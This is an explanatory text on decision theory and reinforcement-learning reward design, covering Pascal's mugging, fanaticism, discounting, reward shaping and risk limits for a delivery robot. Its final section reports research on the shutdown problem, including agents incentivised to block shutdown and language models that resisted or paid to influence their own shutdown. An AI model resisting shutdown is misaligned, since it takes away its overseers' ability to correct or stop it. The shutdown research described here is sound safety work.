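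The stranger can overcome any fixed doubt by promising more. Promising more wouldn't work if Pascal's doubt grew as fast as the promise. If he thought that a promise of N days had at most a 1/(2N) chance of coming true, no offer could be worth more than half a day to him. But he would then have to become ever more certain that larger rewards are impossible.

Pascal could also allow for mistakes in his probability estimates. In one of Russell's models, Pascal's estimates are often wrong by a factor of 1,000, and he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. He would then refuse an offer that seems to be worth 100 but accept one that seems to be worth 1,000. He should also raise his lowest estimates, because they are probably too low, which makes him more willing to deal with muggers who look especially dishonest. Allowing for error changes how large a promise has to be before Pascal accepts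 it, but he still accepts one that is large enough.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem does not depend on expected value. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

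Any theory for ranking such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- **Reckless:** for any certain reward and any positive probability, however small, the theory prefers that probability of some larger finite reward.
- **Timid:** in some cases, no increase in a reward, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- **Intransitive:** the theory ranks A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

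The proof follows the devil's trades. If a theory isn't timid, some larger reward always makes up for a 0.1% fall in the probability. After 13,809 such falls, the probability is below one in a million, and more trades can make it as small as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble must be better than the certain reward at the start, so the theory is reckless.

An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if value has no upper limit and timid if it does. An agent with intransitive preferences can accept every trade and still prefer its original ticket to the last one, but it will then pay to end up back with the ticket it started with, like the person who lost two cents.

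Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, replies that people can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational. The dying person could then stop after, say, ten trades, with a 99% chance of living ten billion years. But this reply gives no reason to accept the tenth trade and reject the eleventh, and an artificial agent needs a rule for when to stop.

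### The case for recklessness

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that we should accept recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that is certain to prevent one death from malaria or to research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. He concludes that the research is the better option, however small its chance of success.

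He accepts that this seems wrong but thinks our intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. His main argument is that every way of avoiding recklessness has worse consequences.

If an agent's utility is bounded, multiplying every reward by the same number can reverse its preferences. Suppose its utility for a total value of v is v/(1 + v), which never reaches 1. It prefers a 1% chance of 1 to a certain 0.001, because the expected utilities are about 0.005 and 0.001. If we multiply both rewards by 1,000, it prefers the certain reward, because the expected utilities are now about 0.01 for a 1% chance of 1,000 and 0.5 for a certain 1. Wilkinson argues that if v already measures moral value, multiplying everything by the same number shouldn't change the ranking. An agent that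 avoids both this reversal and recklessness must be extremely sensitive to probability. For some pair of almost equal probabilities, it never prefers a reward at the lower probability to one at the higher, however large the first reward and however small the second.

Events that nobody can affect can also change the ranking, so the agent would have to learn about them before deciding which charity to support. The same agent prefers saving one life for certain to a 10% chance of saving 1,000, with expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.1. Suppose it then learns that 1,000 happy people lived in ancient Egypt and adds them to the total under both options. Saving one life for certain now adds only 0.000001 to its expected utility, while the gamble adds 0.00005, so it prefers the gamble.

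Uncertainty about distant events can lead to recklessness even without a utility function. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, explains the argument with a distant planet. Suppose a safe option creates one happy life, and a risky option has a 1% chance of creating 101. The planet has a 1% chance of having no happy lives, and an equal share of the remaining 99% for each number from 1 to 100. The risky option succeeds exactly when the planet has none. The totals for both places together are:

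| Total number of happy lives | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The risky option moves 0.01% of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 101 and changes nothing else. This makes it better by stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a gamble. If the planet is irrelevant because nobody can affect it, the risky option must also be better when the planet is left out. The same argument works for any smaller probability if the number of lives is large enough.

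### Russell's objections

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) shows that the principle behind this argument, that we can ignore whatever we can't affect, contradicts stochastic dominance in St. Petersburg games. Two machines of the kind described earlier, one here and one on the distant planet, each pay 1, 3, 7 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each machine is worse than a St. Petersburg game, which pays one unit more with the same probabilities. If we can judge each place separately, two St. Petersburg games must be better than two machines.

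But the payments can be linked. Suppose both St. Petersburg games use the same coin, so each pays 2ⁿ. A second coin decides which machine pays 1, and the other pays 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each machine's possible payments still have the same probabilities as before, but together the machines always pay 2 × 2ⁿ, as much as the two St. Petersburg games. Two gambles that always pay the same amount can't differ in value, so we can't always judge each place separately.

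We can still reach Wilkinson's conclusion, recklessness, and avoid Russell's contradiction if we ignore distant events only when they are statistically independent of our own options. Kosonen notes that this restricted principle needs its own justification, because the intuitive reason for ignoring a distant planet seems to apply whether or not events there are independent of our options.

Wilkinson also shows that if we reject recklessness, some uncertainty about events in the ancient Indus Valley would make a risky option better than a safe one, even though we know we would stop preferring it once we learned what happened, whatever that was. He considers this deeply irrational. But reckless agents have a similar problem. They value a St. Petersburg game above any finite prize, so they would rather swap whatever prize they win for a new game.

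A trader can exploit this. Suppose an agent owns a game that pays 2ⁿ + 1. After seeing its prize, the agent will pay $100 to exchange that prize for an ordinary St. Petersburg game. It knows this in advance and prefers the game it already has, so it will pay $50 now to rule out the exchange, even though it could keep the game for free by declining every offer.

Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game for every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected value. They also show, under weak extra assumptions, that a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite one. Russell doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is correct. His results weaken Wilkinson's case, because the general principles that make recklessness look unavoidable are inconsistent with it.

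### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 treating very small probabilities as zero. In Kosonen's description of the simplest version, an agent assumes that very unlikely outcomes won't happen and then maximises expected utility as usual. This agent would refuse Pascal's mugger and give the $2,000 to the malaria charity.

The rule depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A one-half chance of ten happy years can also be described as chances of many slightly different lives, each of which may be too unlikely to count. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version that ranks each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small fixed share of the probability at each end, except to break ties.

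Any fixed threshold makes some differences in probability infinitely important. If the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives is just below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one. The agent can also still take long shots above the threshold. With a threshold of one in 100,000, someone facing the Lifespan Dilemma would accept about 11 million trades and stop only when the chance of survival was just above one in 100,000.

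Small risks can also add up. If the machine has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking down at each step, an agent that applies the same threshold to each step separately will treat every step as safe, even though the machine has a 63% chance of breaking down within a million steps. Judging the whole plan at once avoids this mistake, but the agent then needs a reason to choose one plan length over another.

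An agent that ignores tiny probabilities can also lose money by changing its mind. Kosonen considers one such case, the Independence Money Pump, a difficult challenge for this approach. Suppose an agent with the same threshold prefers a one-in-50,000 chance of an enormous reward to a certain reward of 1. If it must first win a lottery with a 10% chance of success, its total chance of the enormous reward is only one in 500,000, so it ignores that chance and pays a penny to switch to the smaller reward. If it wins the lottery, it pays another penny to switch back. If it had refused the first switch, it would have had the same chance of the enormous reward and kept both pennies. It could avoid the loss by making a plan and keeping to it, but it would then have to act against its preferences at one of the two moments.

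### The Pasadena game

Some gambles don't have an expected value at all, not even an infinite one. In the Pasadena game, which Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, a player again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

which adds up to about 0.69. But if we take two losses after each win, the same terms become

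1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

which adds up to about 0.35. The wins alone have an infinite sum and so do the losses, so a suitable order can produce any total. The rules of the game don't make any order the correct one for calculating an average. The machine with bounded rewards and β below 1 never has this problem, because its total is finite even if we count every loss as a gain, and such a sum is the same in any order.

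An agent that compares games by their expected values can't rank the Pasadena game against a game that always pays 1 more, although the second is plainly better. It can rank them if it instead averages the difference between their payoffs, which is always 1.

The total value of the real world, including its future, may also have no average. Wilkinson represents uncertainty about the value of remote events with a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink so slowly that it has no average. He reports an argument by Christian Tarsney that our evidence about the number of inhabited planets supports similar distributions, and adds that a reasonable agent would give them at least some probability. If an agent gives any probability to a Cauchy distribution for the total value of the world, its overall estimate has no average either. Comparing options by the difference in their value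 still works if both leave the remote events unchanged. It may fail if the options have unpredictable effects on the whole later future, because the difference could then have the same slowly shrinking tails.

### How discounting limits tiny probabilities

A discount prevents these problems if the reward at each step is also limited. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no return can exceed R/(1 − γ), so an event with probability ε can contribute at most

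εR/(1 − γ)

to the expected return. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, a one-in-a-billion chance of an endless run is worth at most one ten-millionth. Pascal should keep his wallet if he discounts each day in this way, because a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of happy days can't be worth more than 10⁻¹⁴ to him, whatever number the mugger promises.

This is a form of bounded utility, with R/(1 − γ) as the upper limit. An agent that discounts is therefore timid about lengths of time. If each happy year is worth 1 and γ is 0.99 per year, the devil's offers have these expected values:

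| Years offered | Probability | Expected discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 63.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 99.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 99.6 |

The agent accepts three trades and rejects the fourth, because 1,000 years are worth almost as much as an endless life. With γ = 0.999999, it would accept seven and stop with a 99.3% chance of ten million years. An endless run can be worth up to a million at that discount, so a one-in-100,000 chance of one is still worth up to 10. Kosonen makes the same point about bounded utility in general, that the agent's choices can still look fanatical if the limit is very high.

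Discounting alone doesn't limit the size of the reward at any one step. If a mugger promises a single reward of 10²⁰ tomorrow, a discount factor of 0.99 hardly reduces it. Pascal would need a separate limit on R to refuse the offer.

One advantage of the discounted sum over the utility function v/(1 + v) is that it adds rewards from different times separately, so events in ancient Egypt add the same amount to every option and can't change the ranking. But it does this by giving distant years less weight, and Beckstead and Thomas object that the value in the best kinds of lives shouldn't count for less merely because those lives are far away. With γ = 0.99 per year, saving one life today is worth more than saving 23,000 lives in 1,000 years, even if both are certain.

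Suppose the research in Wilkinson's example is certain to succeed and will create a trillion units of value every year, forever, starting in 10,000 years. At γ = 0.99 per year, that whole future is worth about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ units today, so an agent that values saving one life at 1 unit still chooses the malaria charity. It would reject the research at any probability of success, so the small probability that made the example seem fanatical doesn't affect its choice.

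If the factor of 0.99 is instead a known chance of surviving each year, later lives don't count for less just for being later. But if the risk is uncertain, as with the hazards discussed earlier, even a small chance that it is far lower can account for most of the expected value. This restores the influence of tiny probabilities, which the discount had removed.

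## How should reward and utility be set for a simple agent?

A designer can settle most questions about a simple agent's rewards with arithmetic before training it. The step reward, the discount and the values of the endings together determine how much risk the agent will take, so changing one can change the effect of the others.

Suppose a robot is offered the job of carrying a parcel to a customer. Delivery gives a reward of 100 and ends the run. One route takes 10 steps but has a 2% chance of breaking the robot at the end, before it hands over the parcel. Another takes 30 steps and has no risk. The robot can also decline the job, which ends the run with a reward of zero.

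### The step reward and the price of risk

Let c be the cost of each step and B the penalty for breaking. Without a discount, the risky route is worth 98 − 10c − 0.02B and the safe route is worth 100 − 30c. The safe route is better when

B > 1,000c − 100.

With a reward of −1 per step, the robot should take the risky route unless the penalty for breaking is more than 900. With −0.1 per step, both routes are worth 97 before the penalty, so any penalty makes the safe route better. A designer who chooses −1 just to make the robot hurry therefore needs a much larger breakage penalty to keep it on the safe route.

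With γ = 0.999, a reward of +1 per step makes driving around forever worth 1,000, while the safe route is worth about 127 and the risky one at most 107. Lowering γ to 0.98 would make delivery better than driving around, but the robot would then take the risky route unless the penalty for breaking exceeded about 730. Removing the positive step reward is simpler.

### A value for every ending

If the designer doesn't assign a value to an ending, it is usually treated as zero, which can make breaking the better option for a robot that gets a negative reward at each step. If the customer is 150 steps away at −1 per step and the robot can't decline the delivery, delivering is worth −50, while driving down the nearest stairs on its first move is worth −1.

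Kostrikov and colleagues' agents learned from an expert's runs how much ending a run is worth, but a designer without such examples has to choose that value. Knox and colleagues propose using money as the unit of reward for self-driving cars. For the delivery robot, a delivery might earn $100, each step cost $0.10 in electricity and wear, and a new robot cost $3,000. The safe route is then worth $97, the risky route is worth $37, and declining the delivery is worth nothing. If the robot could injure someone, the designer would also have to put a price on injuries, which is much harder to agree on.

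### A discount that fits the task

A discount makes the robot hurry even when steps cost nothing. With a step reward of zero, the results are:

| γ | Present value of 100 after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Breakage penalty needed for the safe route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.9 | 4.2 | About 4,290 |
| 0.99 | 90.4 | 74.0 | About 810 |
| 0.999 | 99.0 | 97.0 | None |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | None |

At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, more than three times the length of the safe route, but the robot still takes the risky route unless the penalty for breaking is more than about 810. An effective horizon longer than the task is therefore not enough to ensure that the robot takes the safe route. It is safer to check how much weight the final reward keeps at the end of the longest acceptable run. For the reward to keep 95% of its weight after 30 steps, γ must be at least 0.9983.

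If a task always ends, the designer can leave out the discount when deciding which behaviour is best. Knox and colleagues leave it out when they evaluate driving rewards, although nearly all the papers they studied used a discount to help the agent learn. A designer can also train with a lower γ, after checking that the safe route still has the higher return at that γ.

Discounting can help when extra steps are wasted. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies how to train agents that work over many turns, calls the lower value of longer runs a "length tax". In its experiments, discounting shortened runs at all three levels of difficulty. But the delivery robot's 20 extra steps aren't wasted, because they let it avoid the risk of breaking.

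### Comparing whole runs before training

The designer can list a few good and bad runs and calculate their returns. Three possible reward designs for the robot give:

| What the robot does | −1 per step, no breakage penalty | −0.1 per step, breakage penalty of 3,000 | +1 per step, no breakage penalty, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe route | 70 | 97 | 127 |
| Takes the risky route (average) | 88 | 37 | 107 |
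| Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks on the first step | −1 | −3,000 | 1 |
| Drives around forever | Falls without limit | Falls without limit | 1,000 |

Only the middle design makes the safe route best. Even with that design, a robot that could neither deliver nor decline would do better to break itself than to drive for more than about 30,000 steps. If this can happen, the robot needs another way to end the run.

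In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox recommends rewards whose total is easy to interpret. Without discounting, a reward of −1 per step until the goal makes the return equal to minus the number of steps taken. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise makes the expected return equal to the probability of success. With the second reward, the delivery robot would take the safe route but have no reason to hurry.

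Designers more often adjust the reward until the trained agent behaves well. In a survey of 24 expert practitioners, Knox and his colleagues found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Their experiments also showed that the best reward function for one training setup could be worse than others in a different setup. Comparing returns avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm.

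The comparison requires a full description of the task. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers, and only one gave the reward function, the discount, the conditions for ending a run and the length of a step. They had to get the missing details for the other nine from the authors.

### Indifference probabilities

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still lead an agent to take too much risk. In one of Knox's examples, a successful drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. This is the right order, but a drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent would choose it over staying parked.

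The indifference probability is the chance of failure at which the gamble and the safe default have the same value. Write S for the return from success, F for the return from failure and A for the return from the safe default. Setting A = (1 − q)S + qF and solving for q gives

q = (S − A)/(S − F).

In Knox's example, q is 10/60, so an agent that maximises expected return would drive with any chance of crashing below one in six.

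In the robot's choice between the two routes, the highest chance of breaking it would accept to save 20 steps is q = 20c/(100 + B), where c is the penalty per step and B is the penalty for breaking. With a reward of −1 per step and no breakage penalty, this limit is 20%. A breakage penalty of 900 lowers it to 2%. If the designer would accept a risk of at most one in 1,000 to save that time, the breakage penalty has to be 19,900.

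The designer should also check this penalty against the option of declining. If the short route were the only one, the robot would decline the job whenever the chance of breaking was above 90/20,000, or 0.45%. Suppose the designer thinks a delivery is worth a 2% risk of breaking. No breakage penalty can meet both requirements while delivery earns 100 and each step costs 1. Raising the delivery reward to 410 and setting the penalty to 19,590 meets both. Multiplying all three numbers by the same positive amount doesn't change the robot's choices, so the designer could instead keep the delivery reward at 100 and use a step cost of about 0.24 and a penalty of about 4,780.

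The training program can undo these choices by clipping rewards, which means replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest allowed value. Knox warns about this and gives the example of +1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for a collision. If the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the highest acceptable chance of a collision rises from about one in a million to one in two. Dividing all the rewards by a million would keep the original limit, but the reward for arriving might then be too small for the agent to learn from.

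### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to published rewards for self-driving cars. Of the ten papers they examined closely, nine gave enough information to estimate the returns. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine papers, the car that crashed had the higher return.

A reward for each step of driving can easily have this effect. One reward function in Knox's slides gives up to 1 per step for speed and −10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset the penalty for one collision.

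For the other two papers, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference probability between driving and staying parked, then converted it to a distance. If p is the chance of success at that point, there are p/(1 − p) completed trips for every trip that crashes halfway, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a completed trip.

With p = 0.99 and trips of one kilometre, the agent would accept a collision every 99.5 km. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would score driving higher than staying parked if the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as the paper estimates drunk 16–17-year-old drivers do in the United States.

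That rough estimate multiplies the collision rate for drivers of that age by 37 to allow for alcohol. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, the crash rate acceptable under the reward function would still be 200 times as high. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, and the audit examined their rewards but not how often the trained cars crashed.

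### When a heavy penalty stops learning

Large penalties can stop an untrained agent from practising, as happened with the walking robot that stopped in front of obstacles. Suppose an untrained robot breaks at the end of 30% of its trips, even on the safe route. With the penalty of 19,900 and a step cost of 1, a trip is worth about −5,930, so declining it is far better. A trip becomes worthwhile only when the chance of breaking falls below 0.35%.

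Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty gradually during training. With a penalty of 100, an attempt is worth 10 to the beginner robot. Once the robot breaks on only 1% of its trips, the penalty can rise to nearly 6,900 before declining a trip becomes better than attempting it.

A penalty for breaking that suits a robot that is still learning is too small for a finished one. With a penalty of 100, the finished robot would accept up to a 10% chance of breaking to save 20 steps. The designer should therefore fix the final penalty in advance, treat the smaller ones as training aids, and evaluate the robot with the final penalty.

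### Rewards for progress

A designer might also help the robot learn by rewarding progress. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, plus 3 if it takes the robot towards the customer. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot has the same kind of reason to loop as the bicycle agent. Subtracting 3 for each step away changes the loop's total to −2.

Potential-based shaping extends this correction to any route and any discount. As before, Φ(s) is the potential of state s, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over the first few moves, the extra rewards add up to

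[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each move adds a potential that the next move subtracts with the same weight. After T moves, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the return has changed by only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The robot can't affect the potential of its starting state, and the other term shrinks to zero in an endless run if the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.

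With a discount, the extra rewards around a loop don't always add up to zero. Suppose the starting state has a potential of −30 and γ is 0.99. If the robot steps away and comes back, it earns an extra (1 − 0.99²) × 30, or about 0.6. But the loop also delays all the later extra rewards, lowering their value from 30 to about 29.4. The total is 30 with or without the loop, so the robot gains nothing from it, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* also explains.

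Potential-based shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proved that any other extra reward for moves between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment.

### Why the potential must be zero at endings

After a run ends, no later move subtracts the potential of its final state. Suppose the potential rises from 0 at the depot to 90 at the customer's door, there is no discount, and breaking gives a reward of −50. The door turns out to be locked, so the robot can't deliver. Declining has a return of 0. Driving to the door by the short route and breaking there has a return of −10 − 50 = −60. If the broken state keeps the potential of 90, that return rises to 30, and breaking becomes better than declining. If the broken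 state has a potential of zero, the last move subtracts the 90 and the return is −60 again.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grzes, 2017) is the usual source for this rule. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also applies it when a training program cuts off a run after a fixed number of steps. If the program still counts the value of the next state after a time-out, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, the run hasn't really ended, so the potential can stay.

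*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that under this rule, if the only reward is for reaching the goal, every finished run that misses the goal has the same return, however close it came. Its method keeps other potentials at endings to speed up learning, and so gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### What shaping can and can't improve

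The guarantee doesn't require an accurate potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this fact to keep improving a potential throughout training with help from a model that interprets images and text. But when an agent learns from stored experience, combining an old potential for one state with a new potential for the next will break the cancellation.

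The guarantee also doesn't mean that the agent will learn quickly. Müller and Kudenko tested what should be an ideal potential, the true value of each state, on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents whose initial value estimates were all −1 or all 1 still hadn't learned a stable policy after 100,000 training steps. With initial estimates of 0.01, the agent learned quickly. Adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the endings can help in a similar way, but it may make all endings look too good or too bad early in training.

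*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that a simulated humanoid robot learned only slightly faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping. The main advantage of potential-based shaping was that the results depended much less on the size of the extra rewards.

Potential-based shaping also can't correct a bad task reward. If a reward of +1 per step gives driving around forever the highest return, driving around forever will still have the highest return after shaping.

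### Average reward

If the robot starts a new job as soon as it finishes one, the designer can avoid choosing a discount by maximising the robot's average reward per step. Suppose steps carry no penalty and a broken robot returns to work after 1,000 steps of repair. The safe route earns 100/30, or 3.33 per step. A trip by the risky route takes 10 steps plus an average of 20 steps of repair, so it earns 98/30, or 3.27 per step. If repairs take only 100 steps, the risky route earns 98/12, or 8.17 per step, and is better unless each repair also carries a penalty of more than 2,900. The average already accounts for the deliveries the robot misses during repairs, so the designer doesn't have to guess the value of its time.

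If breaking is permanent, any repeated risk brings the long-run average down to zero, as it did for the machine with a constant hazard. The safe route is then better however long it takes, and any two routes that both carry some risk are tied at zero.

### Bounded utility

A limit on total value keeps tiny chances of enormous prizes from deciding what the robot does, but its choices may then depend on what it earned earlier. Suppose its utility is its total earnings for the day, limited to between −1,000 and 1,000. Each step costs 1 and breaking costs 900, so the two routes would normally be equally good. Near either limit they are not:

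| Earnings so far | Gain in utility from the safe route | Average gain from the risky route |
|---|---|---|
| 950 | 50 | 31 |
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| −950 | 70 | 87 |

After a very good day, the robot avoids the risk because it has little to gain and a lot to lose. It takes the same risk after a very bad day, when breaking can lose it only another 50. The lower limit therefore has to be well below any total the robot is likely to reach, or the breakage penalty will stop deterring the robot after a bad day.

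### Hard limits on risk

The designer can set a maximum probability of breaking, instead of a penalty for it, and have the robot choose the best policy within that limit. This problem is a constrained Markov decision process. With a limit of 1%, the robot can't always take the risky route, however large the penalty for each step.

If the limit applies to the average over many trips, the robot can still take the risky route half the time. With a reward of −1 per step and no breakage penalty, choosing the route by coin toss is worth 79, compared with 70 for always taking the safe route. A breakage penalty of 900 would make the two routes equally good, so the limit has the same effect as a penalty of that size. The designer can therefore choose an acceptable risk and calculate the penalty from it.

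A hard limit on risk applies no matter how much reward the robot loses by choosing safety. If the safe route took 90 steps, it would be worth only 10, but the robot still couldn't take the risky route, worth 88, more than half the time. If every route had a 2% risk, the robot would have to decline at least half its jobs. A small rise in a route's estimated risk, from 0.99% to 1.01%, can also mean that the robot is no longer allowed to use it every time.

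The designer also has to decide what period the limit covers, because small risks add up. To keep the total risk over 100 trips below 1%, the robot could take a risk of only about 0.01% per trip.

Such small risks are difficult to verify. Even if a robot completes 299 trips without breaking, its designer can only be 95% confident that the risk is below 1% per trip. To be equally confident that the risk is below one in 1,000, the designer would need to see about 3,000 trips without a breakage. A large penalty doesn't avoid this problem, because choosing the right route still requires an estimate of the risk.

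### Rewards that compare only runs of equal length

Someone may also want to switch the robot off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what would happen if the button weren't pressed, and presses the button itself if it prefers being shut down.

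For the delivery robot, a shutdown reward equal to the value of continuing would remove both incentives. But with a reward of −0.1 per step, the value of continuing rises from 97 at the start of the safe route to 99.9 just before delivery, so the shutdown reward would have to change at every step. The designer could instead penalise tampering with the button. Thornley rules this out by assuming that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, but Thorstad notes that some natural solutions reject this assumption.

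*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. Its reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), is meant to train an agent to do as well as it can for any given length of run and to choose randomly between lengths.

Suppose the robot can make two deliveries before a planned shutdown, or block the shutdown and make four. With ordinary rewards, blocking is worth twice as much. In a simplified version of DReST, the designer divides the robot's reward by the most it could get in a run of that length, so the best run of either length scores 1. The robot then repeats the task, and the designer multiplies its second score by 0.9 if it chooses the same length again. Two of the best runs of the same length total 1.9, while one of each length totals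 2. If the robot can't remember its earlier choice, its best policy is to choose each length half the time.

In the 2024 experiments, simple agents on small grids learned both to collect rewards effectively and to vary the length of their runs. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They report that agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward.

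They also tested whether language models would pay to influence when they were shut down, a choice that differed from those in training. Training lowered the average probability of this from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing the shutdown was the most likely choice on 59% of prompts for Qwen and 53% for Llama before training, but on at most 1% afterwards. A model that samples its actions according to its trained probabilities would still influence the shutdown fairly often.

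Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The 2026 usefulness scores don't settle this, because they measure how well an agent does at each run length, not whether it keeps running when it should. Thorstad adds that whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how strongly AI systems resist shutdown, and he considers the evidence on this limited. In one study he discusses, three of thirteen models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs while solving maths problems. In a follow-up by DeepMind researchers, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in the three models tested.

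For the delivery robot, the result depends on when a run ends. If it ends on delivery, the two routes produce runs of different lengths, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. If it ends at a planned shutdown, the robot can compare the routes within runs of the same length. The designer should then treat breaking as a state in which the robot earns nothing until the shutdown, because if breaking ended the run early, the robot would have no reason to avoid it.
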